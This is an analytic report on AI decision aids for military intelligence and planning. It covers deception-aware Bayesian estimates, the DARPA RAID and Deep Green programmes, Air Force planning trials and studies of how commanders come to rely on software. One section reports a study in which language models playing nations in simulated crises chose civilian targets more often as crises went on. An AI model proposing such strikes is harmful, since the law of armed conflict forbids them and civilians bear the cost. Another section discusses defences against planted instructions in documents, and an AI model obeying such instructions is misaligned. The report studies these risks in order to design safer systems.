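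Suppose that before 10:00 the staff thinks the main attack will come at North with probability 0.4 and at South with probability 0.6. If it is coming at North, the sensors will report the vehicles there with probability 0.9. If it is coming at South, a supply column or some other traffic could still produce the same report, with probability 0.2. The belief in North after the report is then:

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 ÷ 0.48 = 0.75

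This calculation treats the enemy as if he did not care what the sensors saw. Now suppose that an enemy attacking at South puts decoys at North half the time, and that decoys produce the report with probability 0.9. The probability of the report when the attack is at South becomes:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55

The belief in North is now:

(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.55) = 0.36 ÷ 0.69 = 0.52

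The sensors report the same thing in both cases. In the first, the report is 4.5 times as likely if the attack is at North as if it is at South. In the second, it is only about 1.6 times as likely, because an enemy who wants the commander to see vehicles at North will place decoys there. A report is strong evidence for a claim only if it would be rare when the claim is false, and decoys make this report common even when the attack is at South.

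| How often an enemy attacking at South uses decoys | Probability of the report if the attack is at South | Belief in North after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.375 | 0.62 |
| Half the time | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Three quarters of the time | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Always | 0.90 | 0.40 |

In the last row, the report has no value because it leaves the belief unchanged. A report would even lower the belief in North, to 0.27, if a real attacker there hid his vehicles well enough to cut the probability of a report to 0.5 while the decoys remained easy to see.

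Nobody at the headquarters can measure how often this enemy uses decoys, so the 0.5 is a judgement. A system that printed only "0.52" would hide that. A more helpful system would show the commander that the answer ranges from 0.40 to 0.75 depending on the decoys, and that the belief in North drops below one half once the enemy uses them more than about 57 per cent of the time. Because the figure depends so much on a guess, it is a weak basis for destroying a bridge, though it is a good reason to look at the vehicles again.

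The starting figure can also mislead. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception, a Cognitive Process Approach*, found that deception seldom fails when it exploits what the target already believes, because people fit contradictory information into their existing view. If the staff had begun with 0.7 for North, the same report would leave them at 0.79, even after they allowed for decoys being used half the time. The system should therefore show the starting figure and its basis, which may include planted reports.

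### Why agreement between sensors can mislead

Suppose a second radar also reports 60 vehicles. Decoys that fool one radar will probably fool another of the same type. If each radar reports decoys with probability 0.9, the second report raises the belief in North only from 0.52 to 0.56. Even if a hundred such radars agreed, the belief would not pass 0.57, because none of them can tell a tank from a decoy. Software that ignores decoys and treats the reports as independent would raise the belief to 0.93 after the second report.

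A different type of observation can change the belief much more. Suppose a drone flies close and sees soldiers unloading bridge sections, which is seven times as likely if the attack is at North as if it isn't. This sighting raises the belief from 0.52 to 0.88. When software chooses what to look at next, it should prefer a sensor that can distinguish between the explanations over one that will repeat what the staff has already heard.

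To do this, the system has to store where each report came from and carry that information through to the screen. At 10:10, the division's system could show the following list.

| Report | Source | Time of observation | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 vehicles at North | Division radar | 10:00 | The original report, which decoys could also cause |
| 60 vehicles at North | Corps intelligence summary, received at 10:05 | 10:00 | Nothing, because the corps copied the radar's count |
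| Tanks near North | Five social media posts of one video | Unknown, first posted yesterday | Little until someone confirms the place and date |
| No bridging vehicles at the road junction | Drone | 09:20 | Little, because vehicles could have passed since |
| No reports from South | No working sensor since jamming began at 09:35 | None | Nothing about whether the enemy is there |

The system has to measure a report's age from when the observation was made, not when the message arrived. Otherwise, the corps summary would look five minutes newer than the radar count it repeats. The language model's summary also has to show which reports repeat others. If the model writes "several sources report armour at North", readers can't tell that the only original sources are one radar count and one video.

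### Blind sensors and rival explanations

The last two rows of the list both concern things nobody has seen. A drone looked at the junction and found nothing, which is weak evidence that nothing is there. Nobody has been able to look at South since 09:35, so there is no evidence either way of what has been there since.

Whether a search found nothing or was jammed can change a commander's estimate of where the attack is coming. Suppose a drone searches the roads to North for bridging vehicles. It would find them with probability 0.8 if the attack were coming there, and something resembling them with probability 0.1 if it were not. If the drone completes its search and finds nothing, the estimated probability of an attack at North falls from 0.52 to about 0.20. If jamming blinds the drone on the way, the estimate should stay at 0.52. If a database records "no bridging vehicles found" in both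 cases, its users would either ignore evidence from a completed search or treat a jammed search as evidence against an attack at North.

*Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) found that adding negative evidence to positive observations improved the results of models that look for deception. To use such evidence, software needs to record every search, including the area covered, the time, and the chance of finding the object if it was there. The map should then distinguish areas that a working sensor has found empty from areas that nobody has searched or where sensors are jammed. Jamming may itself be a clue, since the enemy chose to jam South, but he could also jam a quiet sector to attract attention.

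Software can also help a staff keep more than one explanation in mind. Pfaff imagines a system that flags a group of armoured vehicles as too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suggest that the vehicles may be a feint or may be guarding something valuable, such as air defences. They then have the system search for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit one explanation or the other. In 2004, Stech and Elsässer, in *Midway Revisited*, built a prototype for detecting deception that generated competing hypotheses and then worked through the evidence using a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain claims.

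At the river, the system could keep three explanations on the screen: an assault at North, a deception to draw the reserve away from South, and a supply column. Each would have a short list of what the staff should expect to find if it were true. An assault needs artillery moving forward and engineers near the bank, while a deception needs a real force somewhere else, so the next flight might be more useful over South than over the vehicles everyone is already watching. The system should not drop an explanation just because most reports support another, since that is also what the staff would see if a deception were working.

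### The cost of false alarms

A system that warned of deception at every opportunity would soon be useless. Suppose it examines 1,000 reports, of which 20 are deceptive. If it catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, it raises 67 alarms, of which only 18 are correct. Officers will start to ignore the alarms once they find that nearly three in four are false.

Defences against malicious instructions have a similar drawback. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences on documents containing planted questions. In tasks such as translation and editing, the model should keep the planted question in the text without answering it. No combination did well at both. The most secure defences stopped models from answering in 99.3 per cent of cases, but the models dropped the planted text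 in more than a quarter of cases. The model that dropped the least text answered the planted questions about half the time.

Military documents are full of instructions, so a defence that removes anything resembling a command could delete information an intelligence staff needs. For example, a captured enemy order may contain the sentence "Move the bridging company to South by noon", and that could be the one line that reveals the real attack. The commander would see a translation with no sign that anything was missing, unless the system marked the gap and kept the original.

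Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right threshold for blocking a passage depends on how harmful it would be to obey a planted instruction compared with losing a genuine passage. If obeying the planted instruction would be 50 times as harmful, the system should block any passage with more than about a 2 per cent chance of being malicious. If the two errors are equally harmful, it should block only passages that are more likely malicious than not. An agent that can send orders should have a threshold near 2 per cent. A translation tool that can only display text can be much more permissive, because an officer reads its output before any mistake can affect the force.

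Checking also takes time, which an enemy can exploit even when the check succeeds. The Ukrainian decoys worked by delaying the Russians, even when the Russians later recognised them. When a column passes the road junction, the division has 40 minutes to confirm the report and decide. That is enough time for one half-hour drone flight but not two, so the staff has to choose between a closer look at North and a first look at South.

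## Anticipating outcomes and enemy replies

At 10:10 the staff puts the chance of an attack at North at 0.52, assuming that an enemy attacking at South would use decoys half the time. To decide where to send the reserve, the commander also has to estimate how the division would fare in each case and what the enemy would do if he saw the brigade move.

### Where to send the reserve

Suppose the brigade can go to North, to South or to a central position about an hour from each. The staff estimates that the division has a 0.9 chance of holding the river if the reserve is at the crossing the enemy attacks, 0.3 if it is at the other one, and 0.7 if it starts from the centre. To compare the positions, the staff weights each result by how likely that attack is. If p is the belief in North, moving north gives a chance of:

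0.9 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

| Position of the reserve | If the attack is at North | If the attack is at South | Overall, when belief in North is 0.75 | Overall, when belief in North is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Centre | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| South | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

Given the same radar report, a staff that ignored decoys would hold the belief of 0.75 and send the brigade north, while a staff that allowed for them would keep the brigade in the centre.

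Moving north becomes better than staying in the centre when the belief p passes two thirds, because 0.3 + 0.6p then exceeds 0.7. This is the commander's decision point, and the brigade should stay in the centre until the belief passes it. The staff can work out beforehand which reports would be enough. A sighting of soldiers unloading bridge sections would justify the move because it would raise the belief to 0.88, whereas a second radar of the same type would raise it only to 0.56.

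The same arithmetic can be used to value a drone flight. Suppose a drone searches the roads to North for bridging vehicles, with the same chances of a true or false sighting as before (0.8 and 0.1). If it reports a sighting, the belief rises to about 0.90 and the brigade goes north. If it completes the search without a sighting, the belief falls to about 0.20 and the brigade goes south. Averaged over both results, the flight raises the chance of holding the river from 0.70 to 0.81, as long as the brigade still has time to arrive after the half-hour search.

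These answers depend on someone's estimates. If the true chance from the centre were 0.6, the switch would come at 0.5, and at 0.52 the brigade should already be moving north. The system should therefore show how far each estimate would have to change before another position became the best choice.

The calculation also assumes that the enemy has fixed his plan. If he sees the brigade drive north and can still attack at South, the chance of holding the river is only 0.3, compared with 0.7 if the brigade moves to the centre. Even at a belief of 0.75 in a northern attack, the centre is the better choice if the chance that the enemy will see the move and be able to switch is more than about one in nine. The centre also suits the 06:00 decision because a brigade there can wait until 14:00 before leaving to assemble for the counterattack. The table omits this advantage because it covers only the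 chance of holding the river.

### How a system produces and scores plans

To fill in such a table, a system has to generate courses of action, simulate them against enemy replies and score the results. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) sets out a South Korean design for doing this.

A language model first extracts the task, its purpose and the limits from higher headquarters' order. Other software maps enemy units, using solid lines for those that sensors have found and dashed lines for those it infers from the terrain and enemy doctrine, such as artillery behind a ridge. A generator then combines friendly units, routes and enemy positions into several courses of action, and a simulation plays each against the enemy's most likely course of action. The software scores the results by probability of success, expected losses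 and reliability, and recommends the best course of action.

Park and colleagues report no test of the design, and its step of simulating only the enemy's most likely course of action is risky. When the belief that the enemy will attack at North is 0.52, that attack is still the most likely course of action. Simulating it alone would give a move north a score of 0.9 and the centre 0.7, so the system would recommend the move north, whose real chance of success is 0.61. A system should simulate every enemy action that could change the choice, including a few that the staff thinks unlikely.

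The simulation also omits detail. For large formations, Park and colleagues would divide the terrain into hexagons or squares and give each unit a single number for its combat power. This keeps the calculation manageable, but a model this coarse would not show that the bank at North is too soft for tanks.

Once the operation starts, the system can also compare live reports with the simulation and show the commander which parts of the plan relied on expectations that have proved wrong.

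### Five methods and how they fail

Designers have several ways to predict an enemy's reply, and many systems combine them.

| Method | What people supply | How it predicts a reply | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Doctrine and expert knowledge, written as instructions | Applies the reply that the rules prescribe | The enemy does something that no rule covers |
| Search | A starting position, the possible moves and a way to score positions | Works through moves and countermoves | There are too many futures, so the software drops one that mattered |
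| Reinforcement learning | A simulator and a reward | Plays many games and keeps what earned the reward | The software learns to exploit mistakes in the simulator |
| Game theory | Each side's options and the value each side puts on the results | Assumes that the enemy picks the reply that is best for him | People misjudge what the enemy wants or can see |
| Language models | Orders, reports and a question, all as text | Writes a reply that resembles those in its training text | The reply reads well but breaks a physical limit |

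Rules are the oldest of these methods. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) describes CADET, a US Army project of the 1990s that turned a rough sketch of a battle into a detailed timetable of what each unit would do. An enemy who knows the rules may be able to predict the plan. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an experiment at Fort Leavenworth in which two teams of eight Army officers used a set of planning aids that included CADET. The experimenters asked whether such tools would make plans more predictable, and saw potential for the opposite, because officers could explore more options, including unconventional ones, in the same time. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends on officers using the time they save to consider those options.

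Search works well in chess, where both players see the whole board and the pieces stand still between moves. USC Information Sciences Institute's *Beyond Chess* points out that units in battle move continuously and commanders see only part of the field. Software therefore has to determine what counts as a "move" before it can search.

Reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, can be expensive. *AI and Wargaming* (2020), a review for the British defence ministry's research laboratory, roughly estimated that one training run of AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, cost more than $250,000. It put the cost of the software that mastered the video game StarCraft II at several million dollars, including the development team. Computing has changed since then, but a military user may still have to retrain the software whenever weapons or forces change. *Mastering the Digital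 Art of War* (2024) adds that military wargames are so complex that successes in other games are hard to carry over to them.

Software of this kind is also good at finding loopholes. If a simulator wrongly let lorries drive through deep water, the software might choose a crossing that would be impassable in reality. DARPA's Gamebreaker programme, launched in 2020, made use of this tendency. Wood and colleagues write that it used AI to find imbalances and exploitable rules in commercial games, in the hope of discovering strategies that commanders might overlook. Somebody then has to check whether a winning strategy exploits a weakness in the enemy or just a flaw in the game.

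Game theory accounts for an enemy who reacts. One cautious approach is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. At the river, the worst result is 0.3 for either crossing and 0.7 for the centre, so this approach favours the centre however likely the staff thinks an attack at North is. This protects the division against an enemy who sees everything, but it gives up a better expected result if he sees nothing and is almost certain to attack at North.

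### RAID: predicting the next half hour

DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme, which ran from 2004 to 2008, tried to predict what a live enemy would do. It dealt with infantry fighting insurgents in a city. One part of the software estimated each enemy team's goals and mood from its behaviour. Another used game theory and search to predict where the teams would go and to suggest countermoves. A third looked for deception.

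*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes the first two experiments. A commander led 72 simulated infantry and five armoured vehicles against 60 insurgents controlled by five experienced wargamers. He played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID's predictions and once with a staff of four experts who made the same kind of predictions. The wargamers could not tell which they were facing.

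The side with RAID scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs of games. This is weak evidence that RAID was better, since a fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 18 tosses about 24 per cent of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that difference at 81 per cent, below the usual 95. The results better support the conclusion that RAID did about as well as four experts, which was the goal for that phase.

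RAID had a clearer lead in predicting movement. The staff's predictions of enemy positions were on average about twice as far off as the software's. RAID also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game it labelled a team on the commander's flank as cowardly, so he kept advancing without reinforcing that side, and the team never attacked. Ownby and Kott credit the software with keeping track of every team, while people became distracted by single events.

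In the RAID test games, both sides could see the position, strength and movement of every unit. RAID received this information complete, correct and in a form it could read. Even so, it detected only four of the nine feints the enemy players attempted, and the staff detected three. A commander who has to tell decoys from tanks with a jammed radar has a much harder problem. The commanders in the test also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so the games could not show whether they would have recognised bad advice.

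DARPA planned to hide most of the enemy in later phases of the programme. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) look back on all of it in *Kinetic and Cyber* and describe the enemy forces as mostly concealed. They report that the software's estimates were still significantly more accurate than the staff's on average, but give no figures. They attribute this to people applying a pattern they had learned earlier and then discounting evidence against it. An inventive enemy could therefore cause gross errors. They also found that commanders with more accurate estimates tended to get better results in battle.

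Staffs that consulted each other more had less accurate pictures of the battle. Kott and colleagues suggest that discussion used up attention, but confusing battles may also have given people more to discuss.

### Deep Green: keeping many futures open

In its first experiments, RAID predicted events half an hour ahead in a small battle. DARPA's next attempt, Deep Green, was meant to follow a brigade through a whole operation. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned a plan before anyone could carry it out. According to AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, he wanted officers to keep creating options during the operation, before they needed them.

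Officers would draw a plan on a screen and explain it aloud, and a component called Commander's Associate would turn this into a course of action. A second component, Blitzkrieg, would simulate how the options of all sides might play out. It was meant to produce different kinds of outcomes, such as one side collapsing, one side withdrawing and the other having to decide whether to pursue, or both pulling back with heavy losses. Many combat models of the time instead ran one battle repeatedly and reported the spread of casualties. A third component, Crystal Ball, would compare Blitzkrieg's simulated futures with live reports, update their likelihoods, and warn the commander when a good future was becoming less likely.

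Surdu gave the example of a commander who knows that blowing up a bridge will stop anyone from crossing it, but who may overlook the supplies due to cross it later. At the river, such a system could show that demolishing the South bridge would also stop the 20:00 ammunition convoy.

DARPA left officers to devise most of the plans. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* quotes the agency's explanation that "leaders from the field generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". At first, the software was meant to add only variations on the officers' own plans.

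The main difficulty is the number of possible futures. If two sides each have three options at every decision, each round has nine combinations. Five rounds give 59,049 futures, and ten give about 3.5 billion. Crystal Ball was therefore meant to delete futures that had become very improbable. A research team at the University of Southern California reduced the work by skipping ahead to the next moment when something forced a new choice. The team developed its method in a simple computer game called Arena War, where the software warned a player of threats early enough to respond.

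Deleting improbable futures is dangerous when the enemy influences the reports, because a successful deception would lead the software to delete the future containing the real attack and stop prompting commanders for plans to meet it. A safer rule would keep any disastrous future, however improbable it looked. Live Science's *DARPA is funding AI to help make battlefield decisions* raises a similar concern about SCEPTER, a later DARPA project on AI war games, quoting Avi Goldfarb, a University of Toronto professor outside the project, who expects adversaries to try to make the information less accurate.

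Deep Green's first goal was to analyse three options for each side within 30 minutes, and its final goal was to do so within three minutes. Public accounts of the programme include no test of whether its forecasts helped commanders and no reason for its end. They do show that work continued on its speech and sketch interface. In a 2008 test of 172 military symbols, the best software recognised 73 per cent from a drawing alone and 96 per cent when users also spoke. Army Technology's *DARPA seeks speech sketch interfaces for C2 systems* describes a later contract with the company Adapx for this interface, as part of the programme's third phase. Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution* gives the contract's value as $1.8 million. Earlier contracts for complete systems had been worth $5.2 million and $6.6 million.

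The most likely explanation is that DARPA kept the part that worked and dropped the forecasting. The contracts are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a change of manager or budget could have led to the same contracts.

### What the Air Force's 97 per cent measures

In 2025 the US Air Force compared people and software in three short experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that in the third experiment software generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met the same standard.

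The Air Force judged the options itself, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The problems included planning an air strike, moving aircraft whose base was damaged and protecting a drifting warship. Neither account identifies the individual judges, their criteria or the number of options they scored, and neither mentions an opposing team that responded to the plans. On this evidence, "viable" means that the judges thought a plan could work as proposed, not that it had survived an enemy trying to defeat it.

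The conditions also favoured the best system. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the experiment was designed to put operators under stress and outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of documents beforehand, but the winning company's developers had reorganised the spreadsheets and reworked the text so that their software could use them. The 97 per cent figure therefore reflects a good deal of human preparation and applies only to the best of several tools.

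Part of the advantage is probably still real. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered the documents under pressure, whereas the best tools retained every detail. A tool that always retrieves the correct range of a missile or weight limit of a bridge would help many staffs, even if it had no information about the enemy's intentions.

The second experiment, which matched weapons to targets in the summer of 2025, was reported less favorably. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". As an example, he described software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without taking cloud into account.

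The official report on that experiment, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more positive. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Both accounts can be true, because a system with 70 per cent valid recommendations may match tired people and still make mistakes that any weather officer would catch.

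The tasks in the two experiments differed, so the rise to 97 per cent does not measure improvement on the same test. It also does not show that anyone fixed the mistake with the cloud. In the third experiment, staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand, and the simulation could not fully include weather, so the test could miss an error such as using an infrared weapon in cloud.

More options also mean more to check. If each option has an independent 3 per cent chance of being invalid, about a quarter of ten-option lists will contain at least one invalid plan. If only 70 per cent of options are valid, a list of ten will contain three invalid plans on average. In the second experiment, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. No commander can use a list that long unless software first removes the plans that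 break known limits and groups the rest by how they differ.

Ohlund said none of the tools in the third experiment was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can carry out. Interest in speed has continued. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool built from software agents.

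### Language models in simulated conflict

A model can suggest options that look sound at the start of a crisis and still behave badly later. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) therefore tested language models over many turns. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 played nations in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. Each turn, the models chose actions, including targets to strike, and another model described what happened next.

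All three models chose civilian targets, which the law of armed conflict forbids, with violation rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The choice of supplier can therefore change how much harm a system proposes, even when the models write equally fluent plans.

The models also chose more harmful actions as a crisis went on. Drinkall scored each action by the civilian casualties it would likely cause, and the average score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Testing a model on a single plan would miss this rise. An army should therefore test a planning system over a simulated day or week, with losses and enemy replies, before it relies on the system's advice late in a battle.

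These were general-purpose models that had not been adapted for military use, and no commander reviewed their choices. Newer models may behave differently, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current system would do at the river. The figures are better evidence that behaviour can vary greatly between models and change within a single conflict.

Park and colleagues mention later studies in which Claude, GPT and Gemini models played opposing leaders in a crisis. They conclude that current models can respond to an adversary and reason about escalation. This makes the models useful opponents in war games, where people often have to play the enemy after working on their own side's plan all day. But a convincing portrayal of an enemy general doesn't show that the real one would act the same way, and the model may give him the habits of the generals in its training text.

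Generative AI is safest to use where a poor suggestion does little harm. NATO is experimenting with generative AI that writes diplomatic incidents and other surprises for its war games, according to Wood and colleagues. An umpire can reject a silly suggestion, and an unlikely one may still make the players think. The division's staff could similarly ask a language model for ten enemy replies to a move north, then simulate those that are physically possible.

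### Can AI explain a situation without precedent?

Every method described so far needs a person or program to identify the enemy's possible actions. Writers at the US Army War College disagree about how much AI can help when a situation is new. Pfaff thinks it can help people form explanations. In his example of the oddly spaced armoured vehicles, the software detected the pattern and the soldiers suggested what it might mean.

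Wilcox and Metcalf think that generative AI cannot do abductive reasoning. Philosophers use the term for inferring an explanation for surprising facts, but Wilcox and Metcalf use it more narrowly, for reasoning about problems that have no precedent. They argue that the design of generative models inhibits novel recommendations because the models learn from existing material and predict from its patterns. Command decisions often lack a precedent, so on this view a model fails when a commander most needs help. They add that simulating many battles would not solve the problem, because a simulation also depends on the data that people give it.

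Wilcox and Metcalf draw their evidence from an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which Army strategists on a basic course used the Donovan system to help propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that the students' proposals had failed to address Taiwan. Donovan's output had not mentioned it either. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that the model could not supply a consideration that nobody had given it.

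The exercise gives their claim little support. The students missed Taiwan too, so the exercise does not show a difference between people and machines. Taiwan was also not an unprecedented problem. Public text used to train models covers China's claim to it extensively, so Donovan had very probably encountered it in training. Failing to bring it up is a serious fault in an adviser, but a different one from being unable to reason about the unknown. Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from this exercise, and from a game on 18 July about how people rely on a machine's first plan, "anecdotal and experiential".

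Mathematical results since then contradict the broader claim that models cannot go beyond what they have read. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, people working with the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The models could not have copied either answer from their training text, because no one had found it before.

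In mathematics, however, anyone can check a counterexample, so a model can try many ideas and people can discard every one that fails. A commander cannot check an explanation of the enemy's behaviour in this way, and the enemy may change his mind after the model has answered. The results in mathematics rule out the argument that models are incapable of new ideas by design, but they do not show that a model's new idea about an enemy is likely to be right.

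This strengthens Pfaff's position, provided the staff treats each explanation as something to test. At the river, a language model or a tired captain might add a fourth explanation to the assault, the deception and the supply column. In this explanation, the enemy plans no crossing today, but has learned of the 18:00 counterattack and put vehicles at North so that the division will send its reserve away and destroy its own bridge.

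The staff can check that explanation. If it is right, there should be no bridging equipment on the roads to either crossing, and enemy troops should be digging in behind the jamming at South to meet the counterattack. If a drone found them there, the commander would have to reconsider the counterattack. The table of chances for holding the river could not help with that decision, because every figure in it is conditional on an enemy attack.

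## Presenting assessments so that commanders rely on them appropriately

At 10:10 the division's system estimates a 0.52 chance of an attack at North and recommends keeping the reserve in the centre. The commander may ignore this advice, or may accept it and then approve the next recommendation without reading it because this one made sense. How the screen presents an assessment affects how likely both errors are.

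### Four outcomes of a recommendation

Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers call accepting wrong output misuse and rejecting correct output disuse.

| | The commander accepts the advice | The commander rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Appropriate reliance: the reserve stays in the centre, within reach of both crossings | Disuse: the commander sends the reserve north on a hunch |
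| The system is wrong | Misuse: engineers demolish the bridge that the counterattack needs | Appropriate reliance: the commander keeps the bridge and asks for another drone flight |

"Right" here means the best choice given what the headquarters could know at the time, since a sound plan can still fail.

A single accuracy score does not distinguish between accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. An officer who accepts them all makes 75 correct decisions. A second officer also makes 75, by accepting 60 of the right recommendations and rejecting 15 of the wrong ones. But the first officer acted on wrong advice 25 times, while the second did so only 10 times and rejected 15 right recommendations. If acting on wrong advice can destroy a bridge, the army should prefer the second officer.

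Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not report. It contributed to the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. At the river, a commander might approve the demolition only because the system proposed it. The commander might also forget about South because jamming has stopped the sensors there from reporting and no alert has come.

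Anchoring is a separate bias, in which people who see a number or a plan first tend to judge everything else against it and adjust too little. A colonel's rough plan can anchor a staff just as a machine's can, but software can produce a complete plan before anyone else has started one.

Both biases seem to have affected a team in a US Army War College game on 18 July 2025. Officers on a course for theatre army staffs were planning operations in the Pacific with the Donovan AI system. The organisers had discouraged them from using AI at the outset, but the team asked Donovan for solutions as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this 30 minutes into the game, yet one of them still deferred to the system, saying "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing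 the plan.

This is an anecdote about one team, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not compare that team with one whose flawed first plan came from a person. Any team may find it hard to drop a plan it has worked on for half an hour. Still, the episode suggests that delaying the use of AI does little good unless people use the time to write down their own plan.

### The Navy's response to the Vincennes shootdown

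The USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed. The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which produced a display that listed evidence for and against an assessment.

Morrison and colleagues began with the mistakes experienced officers made on their existing screens. Under pressure, officers recalled aircraft number 7033 as 7003 and attributed one aircraft's actions to another. Better advice would not have prevented these memory errors. The ship already had the correct numbers, but its officers had to find, remember and compare them.

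The designers therefore left the decisions to the officers and displayed the ship's numerical data as pictures. The panel that plotted an aircraft's past movements also showed the range of its weapons and the ship's, so an officer could see at a glance whether the aircraft could hit the ship or the ship could hit the aircraft. Officers wanted to know how old a warning was, so alerts showed their age instead of the clock time.

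In the experiment with eight expert teams, the researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. The display helped teams identify critical contacts through the middle of a scenario but not towards the end, perhaps because the threats had become obvious by then. It did not change how many contacts the teams warned off.

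Observers checked once a minute and found the officers looking at the display 66 per cent of the time. The officers rated its usefulness 5.97 out of 7. They mostly used the panels they could read at a glance. They consulted the written list of evidence less often, but said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

The researchers measured awareness, actions and messages, not how often officers rejected a wrong assessment. Their results are good evidence that presentation can improve a commander's understanding of events, but they do not show whether it prevents misuse.

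### Showing what a system is doing, why, and what it expects

Later researchers studied misuse more directly. In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which adapts Endsley's three levels of situational awareness. Under the model, a system should show what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. At the river, the screen could show that the system recommends the centre, that decoys could explain the radar count, and that the division would have a 0.70 chance of holding the river.

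*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes that used the model. In one of them, Mercado and colleagues had students choose between plans for unmanned vehicles. The students were best at accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice when they had all three kinds of information, and they were no slower and reported no higher workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study and again found better performance, but decisions took longer.

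In another programme, Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while software suggested route changes. Participants were less complacent when the software gave a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, than when it gave a suggestion alone. When the message also gave the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour", complacency returned and performance fell to about the same level as with no reasons. In a second experiment, participants knew more about both routes, and the reasons seemed to make complacency-prone people perform worse.

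The wording may have been the problem, because "1 hour" could also mean how long the fog will last or how far away it is. The naval officers had found the age of an alert useful. The screen at the river should therefore show "drone saw no bridging vehicles at 09:20, 50 minutes ago", which has only one meaning.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) measures the effects more precisely. 131 students each completed 200 missions, in which they chose between two unmanned vehicles using software advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. The screen always showed how the software weighed the vehicles' qualities, and for half the missions it also showed the software's calculations and predicted results. The table gives each effect as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in results that the fuller display accounts for. By convention, 0.01 is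 small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

| Measure | Effect of the fuller display | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting right advice | More often | 0.34 |
| Rejecting wrong advice | No detectable change | None |
| Telling right advice from wrong overall | Better | 0.16 |
| Leaning towards agreement | Stronger | 0.18 |
| Time taken for a correct decision | Shorter | 0.09 |
| Reported workload | Lower | 0.07 |
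| Reported trust | Higher | 0.05 |

With the fuller display, participants rejected right advice less often, but they accepted wrong advice about as often as before, even though the display contained the clues they needed to catch it. For example, if the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. Finding an error also didn't prove that a recommendation was wrong, because a tenth of the right recommendations contained harmless errors.

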